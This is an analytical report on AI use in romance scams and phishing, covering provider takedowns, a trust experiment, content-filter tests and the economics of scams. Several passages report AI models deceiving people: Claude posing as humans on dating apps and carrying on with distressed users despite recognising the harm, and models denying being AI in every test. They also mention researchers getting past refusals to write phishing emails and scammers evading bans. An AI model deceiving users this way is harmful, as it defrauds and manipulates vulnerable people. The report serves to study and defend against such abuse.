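The other network, Date Bait, automated more of the work. It bought social media advertisements for a fictitious dating and escort agency, aimed at Indonesian men with a taste for luxury. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted and then sent him to Telegram. There, automated software and human operators using ChatGPT both handled the conversation. Once the man trusted the receptionist, a human "mentor" took over. The mentor used ChatGPT to write messages pressing him to pay for a series of increasingly expensive tasks, ending with a final demand that the scammers called the "kill".

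The scam network Date Bait was still organized into departments. It used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to write daily reports listing each victim's status, the staff assigned to him and the final sum they aimed to take from him.

OpenAI judged that the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, and the scammers' messages suggested they were taking thousands of dollars a day. Takings of $5,000 a day would equal the assumed takings of about 14 compound workers. One letter to a victim demanded 20.5 million rupiah, which OpenAI converts to $12,000. At early 2026 exchange rates it was closer to $1,200, so individual payments may have been smaller than OpenAI's conversion implies.

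### A chatbot for scammers and a network of dating apps

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two cases involving romance scams. In the earlier one, someone sold AI assistance to other scammers through a Telegram bot. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the bot had more than 10,000 monthly users. It offered several companies' models, advertised Claude as the model with high emotional intelligence, and helped users write to targets in the United States, Japan and Korea. The seller's messages were mainly in Chinese.

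Those 10,000 people were customers of the bot, and Anthropic gives no count of their victims. Each customer still had to find targets, carry on the conversations and collect the money. The case is more useful as evidence of demand, because it suggests that thousands of people were willing to try an AI service designed for romance scams.

The second case came much closer to running without people. A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and pose as people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, at least 25,000 users and about 2.36 million messages. Users browsing the apps saw roughly three AI personas for every real person and could not tell them apart. Messaging used up an allowance, after which users had to buy coins to continue.

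The real people were gig workers whom the studio paid for each message, video call or social media follow. Their main job was to make the apps seem authentic by doing what Claude could not, such as appearing on live video. They wrote little themselves, because a smaller model from another company offered three possible replies and the worker tapped one. A third model made the profile pictures.

The best-documented AI operation in online romance fraud sent about 169,000 messages a day. About 175 workers in a scam compound could have sent as many if each sent one message a minute for 16 hours, so the operation's reach was equivalent to that of part of one compound. Each user received at most 94 messages on average, or fewer than seven a day.

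It is also unclear whether the studio employed fewer people. If personas outnumbered gig workers by the same ratio as their profiles did in the apps, 4,700 personas would imply nearly 1,600 gig workers. The true number may be much lower, since the apps could show the same few workers to many users. Either way, the workers did occasional paid tasks from wherever they lived and needed no compound, guards or dormitories.

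### Which stages still needed people

Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, told the Associated Press that the industry was moving towards a world without human scammers, where AI agents would work around the clock. The published cases support his prediction for some parts of a scam.

| Operation | Contact | Trust-building | Extraction | Cash-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounds using KT or 007TG | Workers with messaging software | Workers, with AI translation and suggested or automated replies | No clear sign of automation | Unknown |
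| Poipet network | Workers, with AI translation | Workers, with AI-written messages | Workers, with AI-written demands and forged documents | Unknown |
| Date Bait | Advertisements and an AI chatbot | Workers and automated software together | Human "mentors", with AI-written messages | Bank transfers and payment wallets |
| Dating apps | AI personas and gig workers inside the app | Mostly AI personas, with gig workers for video | Automatic sale of coins | Payment companies |

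Only the dating apps took payments without staff stepping in, which they did by using a different type of fraud. Romance-baiting ends in a few large transfers, and someone has to talk a frightened or doubtful victim into each one. The studio instead sold conversation in small amounts, so the app could collect the money automatically, as a lawful game does. The studio also needed no money mules, since customers believed they were paying for a real service and ordinary payment companies could handle the money.

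However, each victim probably brings in much less money under this arrangement. Anthropic gives no figure for the studio's income. If each of the 25,000 users had spent an illustrative $20, the total would have been $500,000. A romance-baiting gang could take the same amount from 50 victims at $10,000 each.

None of these cases shows an AI agent running a high-value scam alone from the first message to the last payment. Such scams may still have happened, because an operation that used only open-weight models would leave no trace with OpenAI or Anthropic. But the networks that were caught had access to capable models and still used people for the large payments.

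### What a provider can see

An AI provider can examine what users of its own service type or upload, the model's answers, and the email address, payment card and internet connection behind each account. Its investigators can then look for other accounts that share these details and ban them together.

Scammers sometimes reveal a great deal to the chatbots they use. Date Bait's staff gave ChatGPT their financial accounts and list of victims, and the Poipet network gave it records of its workers' debts. Police would normally need an informant or a raid to get such documents, so monitoring can provide useful intelligence even when the ban achieves little.

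Scammers usually talk to victims on WhatsApp, Telegram or a dating site, and the AI provider sees only the parts that someone pastes into its model. Victims pay through a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange, so nearly every estimate of losses in these cases relies on what the scammers told each other, which they may exaggerate to please a manager.

Even a complete record may look innocent. A request to translate an affectionate message could come from a scammer or from a couple who don't share a language. In the dating apps, the studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single conversation showed the charges or the deception. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few, including some where users had disclosed serious illness or distress, Claude recognised the harm in its written reasoning but kept playing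 the part.

In this case, the account investigation succeeded where the model's trained refusals had failed, but only after millions of messages. Fraud is easier to recognise in the pattern of many accounts than in a single message, which is a reason to put more effort into monitoring and less into refusals. But monitoring requires the provider to look across its customers' conversations, which raises privacy questions.

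Outsiders provided several of the leads. WhatsApp pointed OpenAI to the Poipet network, an independent researcher told Anthropic about the Telegram bot, and OpenAI banned three accounts after the Associated Press shared its findings. This cooperation is a strength, but it also suggests that the providers' own systems had missed these users or had not yet connected them to fraud.

### What a ban achieves

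The makers of KT and 007TG reached the models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another company's model. Banning a maker's account could take the tool away from every scammer who had bought it. Di Girolamo therefore recommends that AI companies verify customers' identities before giving them API access.

CloudSeven's makers seem to have prepared for bans. Its code can connect to more than 20 models and providers, including Chinese services and open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. Di Girolamo notes that users who lose access to one can easily switch to another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also found that the groups it banned increasingly used several models. If a customer can change models through a setting, a ban may delay the scammer by only a few hours, which would raise the cost of conversations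 far too little to make a scam unprofitable.

OpenAI says large scam centres very often restart after a disruption, with some changes to their behaviour. After WhatsApp closed the fake investment clubs, the operators told targets that a competitor had reported them falsely. None of the published scam cases includes the number of groups that regained access or how long it took.

Two cases outside fraud give some idea of what bans achieve. Anthropic banned a service that gave biology researchers in unsupported regions covert access to its models, and the operator was back within days. In the other case, a consultant had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The ban ended Claude's help with the engineering, but the finished system kept working because it ran on local models. A scammer could likewise use a commercial model to write the software and an open-weight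 model to talk to victims. The dating-app studio had already moved closer to the first operator's methods by buying access through resellers and spreading its use over many throwaway accounts.

Bans are more useful when other companies act on the same information. Anthropic gave Apple and Google details of the dating apps and their publishers, and told other AI companies which of their models the studio was using. The studio could replace Claude with another model fairly easily, but it would struggle more to replace the app stores, which brought it users.

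American companies do most of this work by choice. Critics told the Associated Press that the firms have the technical means to do more but little legal or commercial reason to spend the money (*Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*). OpenAI and Google replied that they run robust programmes against such abuse. Both claims can be true, since a robust programme may still be smaller than it would be if the company had to share victims' losses.

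### Using chatbots to spot scams

The same models also help potential victims. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers used it to run them. It saw people use the model to identify and avoid scams millions of times a month. For every scam operation it described that month, ChatGPT had also helped someone recognise the scam and given suitable safety advice.

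This is the best evidence in these cases that a general-purpose model can protect people without any change in the law, but the ratio is hard to interpret. OpenAI can count only the misuse it recognises, and a scammer who asks for a plain translation looks much like any other user, so the true ratio may be lower. The two uses also differ in their effects, because one question to a chatbot can save a person's life savings, while one request from a scammer may produce only a line in a conversation that comes to nothing. But someone who asks whether a message is a scam already has doubts, and romance-baiting takes most of its money from people who have stopped doubting.

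## A week-long test of an AI agent against human operators

Gressel and colleagues had an AI agent and human operators chat with the same volunteers, who believed that both of their chat partners were human. The networks that OpenAI and Anthropic caught do not allow a fair comparison between an AI agent and a human scammer, because nobody tested both on the same people. The team presented the results at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2026, along with their interviews from the compounds and a test of the safeguards that AI companies offer.

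### What the insiders reported

Between 2022 and 2025 the researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts and, for the interviewees' safety, took notes instead of recording the interviews.

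In the Myanmar division, 87 percent of staff worked only on making contact and building trust. Trafficking victims sketched the floor plans, and personnel staff confirmed the numbers.

Some companies separate this work from extraction less strictly. *Inside the economics of Southeast Asia's scam centers* (Hansen, 2026) describes the work of Akshit, an educated Indian man trafficked to a compound in Sihanoukville, Cambodia. One worker there made contact, a second chatted with the target for three or four days, and a third, the "killer", took the money. Akshit did all three jobs at different times. His victims usually paid a few thousand dollars, starting with about $250. Extracting sums of that size may take less skill than Gressel and colleagues suppose, and so may be easier to automate.

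From late 2024, the researchers also asked insiders about AI, and all 34 who were asked said they used it daily. At least three-quarters described using it to translate messages, polish their tone, draft replies from the chat history or swap faces on short video calls. Fewer than 35 percent described automated greetings, or trials in which one worker used a model to answer several targets at once. Nobody reported a scam that AI ran from start to finish, or one in which it did all the trust-building.

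The absence of such reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because workers see little outside their own department and a scam that employed no workers would leave no survivors to interview. The dating-app studio that Anthropic caught in 2026 had already gone further than anything the insiders described.

Managers also strictly ordered staff to avoid Chinese models because they feared government surveillance. They were evidently less afraid of OpenAI, which also monitors its users. A syndicate banned by OpenAI loses an account, but the Chinese police can arrest its members, so monitoring may deter these groups mainly when it can lead to punishment.

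### Captive workers and the price of a model

Insiders said cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying a provider for access to a model. Readers can use Hansen's account to check that claim against current prices.

Akshit's recruiter sold him for $5,000, or $278 a month over 18 months, the length of the contract one Bangladeshi survivor signed. Akshit's team paid $800 a month to anyone who brought in $10,000. Many workers earned only a few hundred dollars, and some earned nothing. A worker who brought in $10,000 or less therefore cost the company about $280 to $1,080 a month, not counting food, housing and guards.

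Providers charge for a model by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose that before each reply the model reads 5,000 tokens of instructions and earlier messages, and then writes 50. A worker who sends one message a minute for 15 hours a day sends 27,000 in a month. At the rates in Anthropic's *Pricing*, without discounts for text the model has already read, the same number of replies would cost:

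| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | 27,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | $3.00 | $15.00 | $425 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $567 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $284 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $14 |

The 2025 price falls inside the range for a human worker. An agent also makes extra requests, for example to summarise the previous day's chat, which would raise its cost. The insiders' claim was therefore believable for a company that paid its captives little or nothing, especially if it had already bought them. The claim no longer holds at $14 a month, provided that a cheap model can do the job and does not refuse.

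In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) ran romance scams in a simulated online environment. Very small models could not manage a scam on their own. Mid-sized open-weight models could, and they cut the cost by more than 90 percent compared with human labour. Costs were also low in *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), a simulation of a simpler fraud, the marketplace scam. Models played both sides of 1,200 conversations, which cost $18.12 in total, or about 1.5 cents each.

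Cheaper conversation would save a compound less than these percentages suggest. If an agent saved the company the full $1,080, that would be about 11 percent of the $10,000 that a worker on target brings in, so an agent that took 11 percent less from victims would cancel the saving. Hansen says that housing, food and security are expensive, so the true saving is larger. It is also a larger share of what a weak worker brings in. Many workers on Akshit's team brought in only a few thousand dollars a month, so $130,000 a year may be closer to a target than to an average. But a compound's profit still depends more on how much money each conversation brings in than on what it costs.

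Compounds can also make more money by giving captives AI software instead of replacing them, as Koorimannil's managers did. In *Four days to make victims fall in love*, Kinetz (2026) quotes him as saying, "Everyone is a robot there," and reports that supervisors walked between the desks with electric batons.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited 36 volunteers from the first author's university and its networks. Four took part in a pilot, 32 began the main study and 22 finished it. Those 22 came from 12 countries, and most had a university degree. The researchers told participants the study was about how people form relationships online.

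Each volunteer had two partners on WhatsApp, one human and one AI agent, and had to chat with each for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days. The chats were friendly rather than romantic. Both partners followed the same general plan for the week, which the researchers based on scammers' playbooks and victims' chats. An ethics board approved the study's use of deception, staff watched the messages for signs of distress, and the volunteers were told about the deception at the end.

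The human partners worked at the university, had six hours of training and chatted as part of their jobs. The agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write messages and OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise each day's conversation. Before writing, it received its invented life story, the plan for the day, the summaries of earlier days and the last 20 messages. Other software made its texting look casual and restarted the conversation after a long silence, unless the volunteer had signed off.

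On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The request simulated a scammer asking a victim to install a fake investment platform.

### What the volunteers did

Volunteers rated each partner on a five-point scale, and the agent came out ahead on every measure:

| Measure | p-value | Effect size (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | 0.004 | 0.70 |
| Connection | 0.020 | 0.54 |
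| Reliability | 0.076 | 0.40 |
| Trust in online conversation | 0.085 | 0.39 |
| Overall | 0.007 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if people on average trusted the two partners equally. For the overall score, it is seven in a thousand. By convention, an effect size above 0.5 is large. Running five tests makes it more likely that at least one result will appear significant by chance, so a common correction lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.01. The differences in emotional trust and the overall score are still significant at that threshold.

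The agent's lead was largest on emotional trust, where the questions favored it. Two of the three asked whether the partner would want to listen, and an agent can always reply with interest. The reliability questions asked whether the partner would keep a promise, which seems closer to what people need to believe before they hand over their savings. The agent's lead on those questions could be due to chance.

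Volunteers also sent 70 to 80 percent of their messages to the agent rather than to the human partner. One volunteer called the conversation with the agent "almost addictive". Part of the agent's advantage may therefore have come from its availability rather than its skill with words. A scam company using an agent would have the same advantage, because a worker with 100 open chats can't give each much attention.

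The agent then persuaded 46 percent of the volunteers (about ten people) to install the app, and the human partners persuaded 18 percent (about four). Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but give no p-value for it.

The statistical significance of the difference depends on how many people installed both apps. Everybody received both requests, so only those who accepted one and refused the other showed a preference. If all four people who obeyed the human also obeyed the agent, then six people obeyed only the agent and nobody obeyed only the human. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3 percent of the time. If one of the four refused the agent, the split would be seven to one, and the probability would rise to 7 percent, above the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. The result is suggestive, but its significance could depend on one volunteer's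 choice.

During the week, a few volunteers suspected that they were talking to a program. Nearly all of them decided they were wrong, even after it forgot a name or introduced itself twice. One volunteer accepted the program's explanation that it was typing between work projects.

After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since people reinterpret small oddities once they know the answer. But guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the conversations must have contained real clues, which the volunteers could use once they had a reason to compare the two partners. Real victims seldom get such a reason, although a warning from a bank or a relative might provide one.

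### How far the comparison holds

*AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) overstates the result, because no scammers took part in the experiment. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. Scam workers have often had months of practice, and managers may beat them if they fail. Gressel and colleagues say their human partners probably did worse than real operators would. The agent outperformed beginners, but how it would compare with an experienced scammer is unknown.

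The difference between the apps is a more serious problem for the compliance result. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the agent recommended a productivity app, each with a different excuse. The agent had also already mentioned, on the fifth day, that it was helping a friend improve the app. The volunteers may have preferred a productivity app, or been more willing to do a favour for someone who had worked on it. The researchers could have separated these explanations from the effect of the partner by swapping the apps for half of the volunteers.

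The study's rules probably helped the agent too. Volunteers could not send pictures or ask for a voice or video call, and a live call is the check most likely to expose a program. Scam compounds can handle live calls with methods such as face-swapping software and human stand-ins, but these require equipment or people that the agent did not use.

Both partners also introduced themselves as part of the study team. Installing an app for a researcher in a university-approved study is less risky than installing one for a stranger. This would raise compliance with both partners, so it casts more doubt on the 46 percent figure than on the gap between 46 and 18 percent.

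The 46 percent is also too high because it leaves out ten of the 32 people who began the main study. They quit for lack of time or interest, and a real scammer fails when a target loses interest. If all ten would have refused both requests, the rates fall to about 31 and 13 percent. Those who stayed had agreed to chat every day, whereas most people never answer a stranger's message, so it would be a mistake to use 46 percent as the density of victims in Herley's formula.

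Romance-baiting can take months, but chatters in Akshit's compound had three or four days and Koorimannil had four, so the test's seven-day length is less of a limitation than it may seem. The agent's memory might have failed in longer scams because it kept only summaries and the latest 20 messages. Newer models can read much more at once. Anthropic says most of its recent models accept a million tokens per request at the standard price. That is enough for around eight months of conversation between two people who exchange 100 short messages (about 4,000 tokens) a day.

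The choice of volunteers could bias the result in either direction. Gressel and colleagues argue that people at a university know more about technology than typical victims, so others may be easier to deceive. But scammers screen for loneliness and money, and a test on volunteers who were neither lonely nor rich is weak evidence of how the people they select would respond.

Nobody in the experiment risked any money. Installing a free app takes a minute and can be undone, so many people who would do that for a pleasant acquaintance would refuse to invest $10,000. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about building trust than about extracting money. It supports the claim that a 2025 agent could keep the trust of educated people for a week at least as well as a briefly trained human. A scam company that kept its senior staff to extract the money would need little more than that,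 because an agent that only matched its junior workers would spare it from recruiting and guarding them.

### Why content filters missed the scam

The last part of the study examined two kinds of software safeguard. One is the training that should make a model admit to being an AI. The researchers gave the agent's instructions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then asked each model whether it was an AI, using five different wordings 20 times each. In all 300 trials the model kept pretending to be human.

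The other kind is the content filter, a program that flags harmful material in messages. AI companies supply these filters to developers who build products on their models. Gressel and colleagues tested three of them on 1,000 conversations written by GPT-4.1, 250 of each type. They counted a conversation as flagged if the filter flagged any message in it.

| Type of conversation | Meta's Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's Moderation API | Google's Perspective API |
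|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

None of the flags in the romance-baiting row was correct. The OpenAI filter, for instance, marked a fond remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) explain in *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix* that another language model judged whether the content behind each flag was harmful.

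The zeros for OpenAI and Google are less significant than they seem, because both companies built their filters to find abuse and other harmful speech, and the filters missed the tax scams too. Llama Guard is a fairer test because its categories include crimes such as fraud. It caught 244 of the 250 tax scams but did not correctly flag any romance-baiting.

Tax scams threaten the victim and demand money, so the evidence is in the messages. The romance-baiting conversations covered only contact and trust-building, when the scammer asks about the target's day and remembers the dog's name. The harm comes later, often somewhere else, when the scammer's senior colleague brings the victim on to a fake investment platform. Even a perfect filter would have found nothing wrong with any individual message.

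This makes the problem hard to solve with a stricter filter. Such a filter would have to flag affection, sympathy and talk of a shared future, so it would interrupt honest couples and lonely people who use a companion chatbot. It would produce an enormous number of false positives, since affectionate messages are common and very few come from scammers.

The OpenAI filter flagged 47 romance-baiting conversations and only one ordinary chat, so its flags may help investigators find suspicious accounts even though the reasons it gave were wrong. But each scam conversation ran for seven days with 30 to 50 turns a day, which gave it hundreds of chances to trigger a flag. Only a comparison with genuine courtships of the same length could show whether fraud, flirtation or length triggered the flags.

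The scam conversations were also synthetic. The researchers could not ethically send victims' real chats to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write new ones from themes in a scammers' playbook. Three experts read 40 percent of these and found them realistic. But GPT-4.1 may write cleaner and more typical scams than real workers do, in which case a filter could flag more in practice.

### Tests of newer models

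The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and commercial safeguards have improved since. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher found that the safety features of the leading models held up against attempts to use the models for romance scams. These safeguards force scammers towards open-weight models.

The dating-app case, in which Claude almost always stayed in character, complicates this result. A likely explanation is that an agent told to run a romance scam can recognise the fraud in its task, while the studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion service. If so, improved refusals would protect best against an operator who gives the whole scam to one model, and less well against a company that uses AI for the friendly conversation and has its staff handle the money, as most of the networks caught so far have done.

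*PreScam* (2026) tested language models on real conversations. It drew 11,573 conversations, covering 20 types of scam, from 177,989 scam reports submitted by the public. The models had to predict whether a conversation was nearing its end and what the scammer would do next. They detected some of the warning signs but did poorly at tracking how the risk grew from one message to the next. This suggests that synthetic data was not the only reason for the failure in the filter test, though the task was different.

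Anyone can repeat the filter test, because Gressel and colleagues published the 1,000 conversations and the code. They withheld the agent and the interview notes for ethical reasons. Another team would have to build its own agent to check the trust result, and could then use current models, experienced persuaders and the same app for both partners.

### The remedies the researchers propose

Gressel and colleagues reported their findings to Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2025. Their main technical proposal is for software to assess whole conversations rather than single messages, and to look for patterns such as quick intimacy followed by talk of investment. Early evidence for this approach is mixed. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) reports that GPT-4o could detect romance scams effectively when given earlier messages, but the models in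 *PreScam* had trouble with a similar task.

Full automation would help a commercial provider detect the scam. A worker who pastes in a sentence for translation reveals only that sentence, while an agent has to send the provider the earlier conversation, or a summary of it, with each request. The provider could then see both sides of the courtship. It would see nothing if the scammer ran an open-weight model, and it might miss any discussion of money that took place in another app.

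The researchers also want providers to make their models disclose that they are AI when asked. This would help suspicious people dealing with a commercial model. The suspicious volunteers in the experiment did ask, and a truthful answer would have ended the deception. But the scammer's software sits between the model and the victim, so a truthful answer might never reach the victim.

Their third technical idea is to give users simple tests that people pass and models fail, such as certain counting or spatial puzzles. These tests may soon stop working, given how quickly models improve. They could also mislead users, because a trafficked worker in a compound would pass them, and a victim who confirms that the correspondent is human may trust that person even more.

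Gressel and colleagues want governments to align their laws on trafficking and cybercrime, and to share intelligence so that police can pursue whole networks instead of low-level recruiters. People forced to commit fraud should have immunity from prosecution and help rebuilding their lives. Safer labour migration and honest recruitment would make it harder for compounds to find workers.

These measures would free captives whether or not AI takes over their work, but several would do little against a scam that no longer needed captives. The exception is the proposal to disrupt the flow of money, because a bank can stop a payment by freezing a mule account without having to find out who wrote the messages or whether an AI did.

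## Automated spear phishing tested on real people

Spear phishing involves much less conversation than romance-baiting, so researchers can test the contact stage with a single harmless email. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested whether software could both research the targets and write the messages. Studies from the previous year had found that AI models needed human help to match expert writers.

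### The 2024 experiment

The team recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offering a $5 gift card. Volunteers gave their university and field of work, and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. For each person in the two AI groups, an agent running on GPT-4o searched the web, usually read two to five pages, and compiled a profile of their projects, interests and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote an email based on the profile.

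| Type of email | Volunteers who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, lightly edited | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI alone | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The profiles were accurate and useful in 88 percent of cases, contained little information in 8 percent, and described the wrong person in 4 percent. Human corrections added almost nothing, since most changed only a word or two. Some models refused to write deceptive emails, both in this study and in the team's later study of older people, but the researchers got past the refusals.

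The tie between AI and human experts isn't strong evidence that they are equally good at phishing. Each group had about 25 people, so the AI's true click rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 71 percent. The experts also sent their whole group the same invitation to join an interdisciplinary research project, without researching each target.

The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), adds that a formatting fault altered the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Oddly, eight of the 11 people who received the faulty version clicked (72 percent), compared with five of the other 13 (38 percent). These numbers are too small to show whether the fault helped, but they make the experts' 54 percent click rate an unreliable benchmark for human skill.

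### When automation beats human writing

Heiding and colleagues also estimated what such emails would earn a criminal. Their model comes to this:

Profit per email = p·q·m − w·t − C

- p is the probability that the target clicks.
- q is the conversion rate, the share of clicks that lead to a payment.
- m is the money from one successful theft.
- w is the hourly wage of the person running the scam.
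- t is the human time spent on one email, in hours.
- C is the other cost of one email.

They set m at $136, based on an industry estimate. Nobody has a credible figure for q, so they borrow conversion rates from lawful online marketing, where the median is 2.35 percent and industry rates range from 0.6 to 7.9 percent. An AI-written email takes one minute of human time and costs five cents, four for the models and one for replacing domains that spam filters block. An email written by a human takes 30 minutes and costs one cent. Building the AI tool takes 260 hours of an engineer's time at $62 an hour, a fixed cost of $16,120.

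With the median conversion rate and the global average wage of $2.25 an hour, the figures for one email are:

| | AI alone | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Expected income | $1.72 | $1.73 |
| Human time | $0.04 | $1.12 |
| Other costs | $0.05 | $0.01 |
| Profit | $1.63 | $0.60 |

At a profit of $1.63 an email, the AI tool has to send about 9,900 emails to recover its $16,120 cost, which agrees with the paper's figure of 9,878. To make more money than the human expert, it has to recover that cost from the difference between their profits, about $1.03 an email, which takes about 15,600 emails. The paper puts this crossover at around 5,000, but at that point the AI operation would still have lost about $8,000, while the human one would have made $3,000. The lower figure may be left over from the 2024 version, which used a Russian wage of $5.47 an hour. At that wage, the crossover is about 6,200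 emails.

The model also counts 30 minutes of work for every human email, although the emails that achieved the 54 percent click rate all used the same text. If the experts had spent 30 minutes once and sent the result to 24 people, their profit would have been $1.68 an email, slightly more than the AI's. Heiding and colleagues plausibly expect a shared text to do worse with a larger and more varied audience, but they didn't measure how quickly its click rate would fall.

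The fixed cost, by contrast, is probably overestimated. Coding agents now do much of an engineer's work, and scam companies already buy software from specialist suppliers. A gang that got the tool for a tenth of the price would beat the human expert after about 1,600 targets.

### Older volunteers

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters journalists to test AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers in California. The volunteers belonged to a seniors' community or a computer club and had agreed to take part in a study about emails. The team sent 268 emails, one to three per person. Twelve people clicked, a rate of 11 percent per volunteer and about 4.5 percent per email.

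Carrier Management (2025), a trade publication, reports that the team used nine different emails from five chatbots, and that five of the nine drew clicks. Emails from Meta's model did best, with eight clicks from 91 messages, while those from OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models drew none. With so few different emails, the difference may come from the stories in them rather than from the models.

The study had no human-written emails for comparison, but another study gives a rough idea of what people can do without AI. Researchers at the Rush Alzheimer's Disease Center in Chicago, whose work Jackson (2023) described in *Scam awareness found to be best defense for older adults*, tried a mock government scam on 644 people with an average age of 85.6. According to Scimex's *How vulnerable are older people to online scams?*, 16.4 percent fell for it, 15.1 percent engaged but were sceptical, and the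 rest ignored it. The two studies measured different things, but their results don't suggest that the AI emails were unusually effective against older people.

One of the 12 people who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, told Heiding and Lermen that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

### A test on 7,700 university staff

Human writers clearly outperformed language models in a much larger experiment. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its compulsory security training. Their software found public information about 52 percent of the staff using only their email addresses, and open-weight models running on the researchers' own hardware wrote the personalised messages.

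| Type of email | People targeted | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a human | 100 | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Generic, written by a human | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |

The human was a senior researcher with phishing expertise who used the same kind of public information and spent seven minutes on each target. The AI took about 45 seconds and cost less than three cents. It used small models, and ChatGPT produced better profiles in an informal trial, so a current commercial model might close some of the gap.

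Among staff with public information online, AI personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about one and a half to two. About 7 percent of these staff clicked on the generic email written by AI, and 5 percent on the one written by a human. Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but most people who received the generic emails had no public information online, and those people clicked less often anyway.

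Personalisation helped least with the people the software found the most information about. Only 6.3 percent of them clicked on their personalised email, compared with more than 12 percent of everyone else. The models tended to paraphrase and drift off the subject when they had a long profile to work from, which made the emails less specific.

These click rates change the result of the economic model. At the median conversion rate, an AI email earns $0.28 with one cent added to its cost for domains, while a human email earns $0.50 if the writer is paid $2.25 an hour. AI earns more per target only if fewer than about 1.2 percent of clicks lead to a payment.

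AI can still write far more emails than a person. In a 16-hour shift, a person could write about 137 such emails, worth $69, while one graphics processor could write about 1,900 in a day, worth more than $500. A gang would therefore do better to keep its human writers if it has a short list of promising targets, and to automate if its list is long.

### AI voices on the telephone

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,100 American adults. Each participant heard a recording or read a transcript of one scam call, voiced by one of six AI models or a human. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5 percent said they would or might have complied. The highest rate, 36.1 percent, was for a cloned voice posing as a sister in distress.

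A human voice asking for a donation reached 32.6 percent, so a good story seems to have mattered at least as much as the technology. Participants judged a recording rather than taking a call, and the totals include people who answered "unsure".

Participants correctly identified AI voices about 70 percent of the time, but human voices only 24 to 46 percent of the time. They seem to have suspected voices of being AI whether or not they were. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller study, found that its 22 listeners also did poorly at telling the two apart.

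*AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a summary of the larger study, estimates that three of the six models would earn $1 to $3 an hour, while human callers would lose $27 an hour at US wages. The comparison depends heavily on the wage. If the researchers used the same US wage as in the email study, $34.55 an hour, a human caller brings in about $7.50 an hour before pay. If paid $2.25 an hour, that caller would make a profit of about $5, more than any of the six models. Heiding pointed out in an online discussion that AI was more cost-efficient in the email study than even scammers in lower-income countries, but a call uses far more computing than an email.

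Here too the advantage of AI is volume. The researchers estimate that the tool, making one call at a time, would need 226 to 655 days of continuous calling to repay its development cost. With 100 calls running at once, it would need between two and seven days.

### From clicks to losses

No participant in these experiments lost any money. In the economic model, the AI tool breaks even when about 5,300 people have clicked and 125 of them have lost $136 each. The researchers measured the click rate but assumed the losses. They also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and acknowledge that this probably makes their profit estimates too high.

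The conversion rate is also likely to fall as a campaign grows, at least for stolen banking passwords, because of the shortage of money mules that Florêncio and Herley described.

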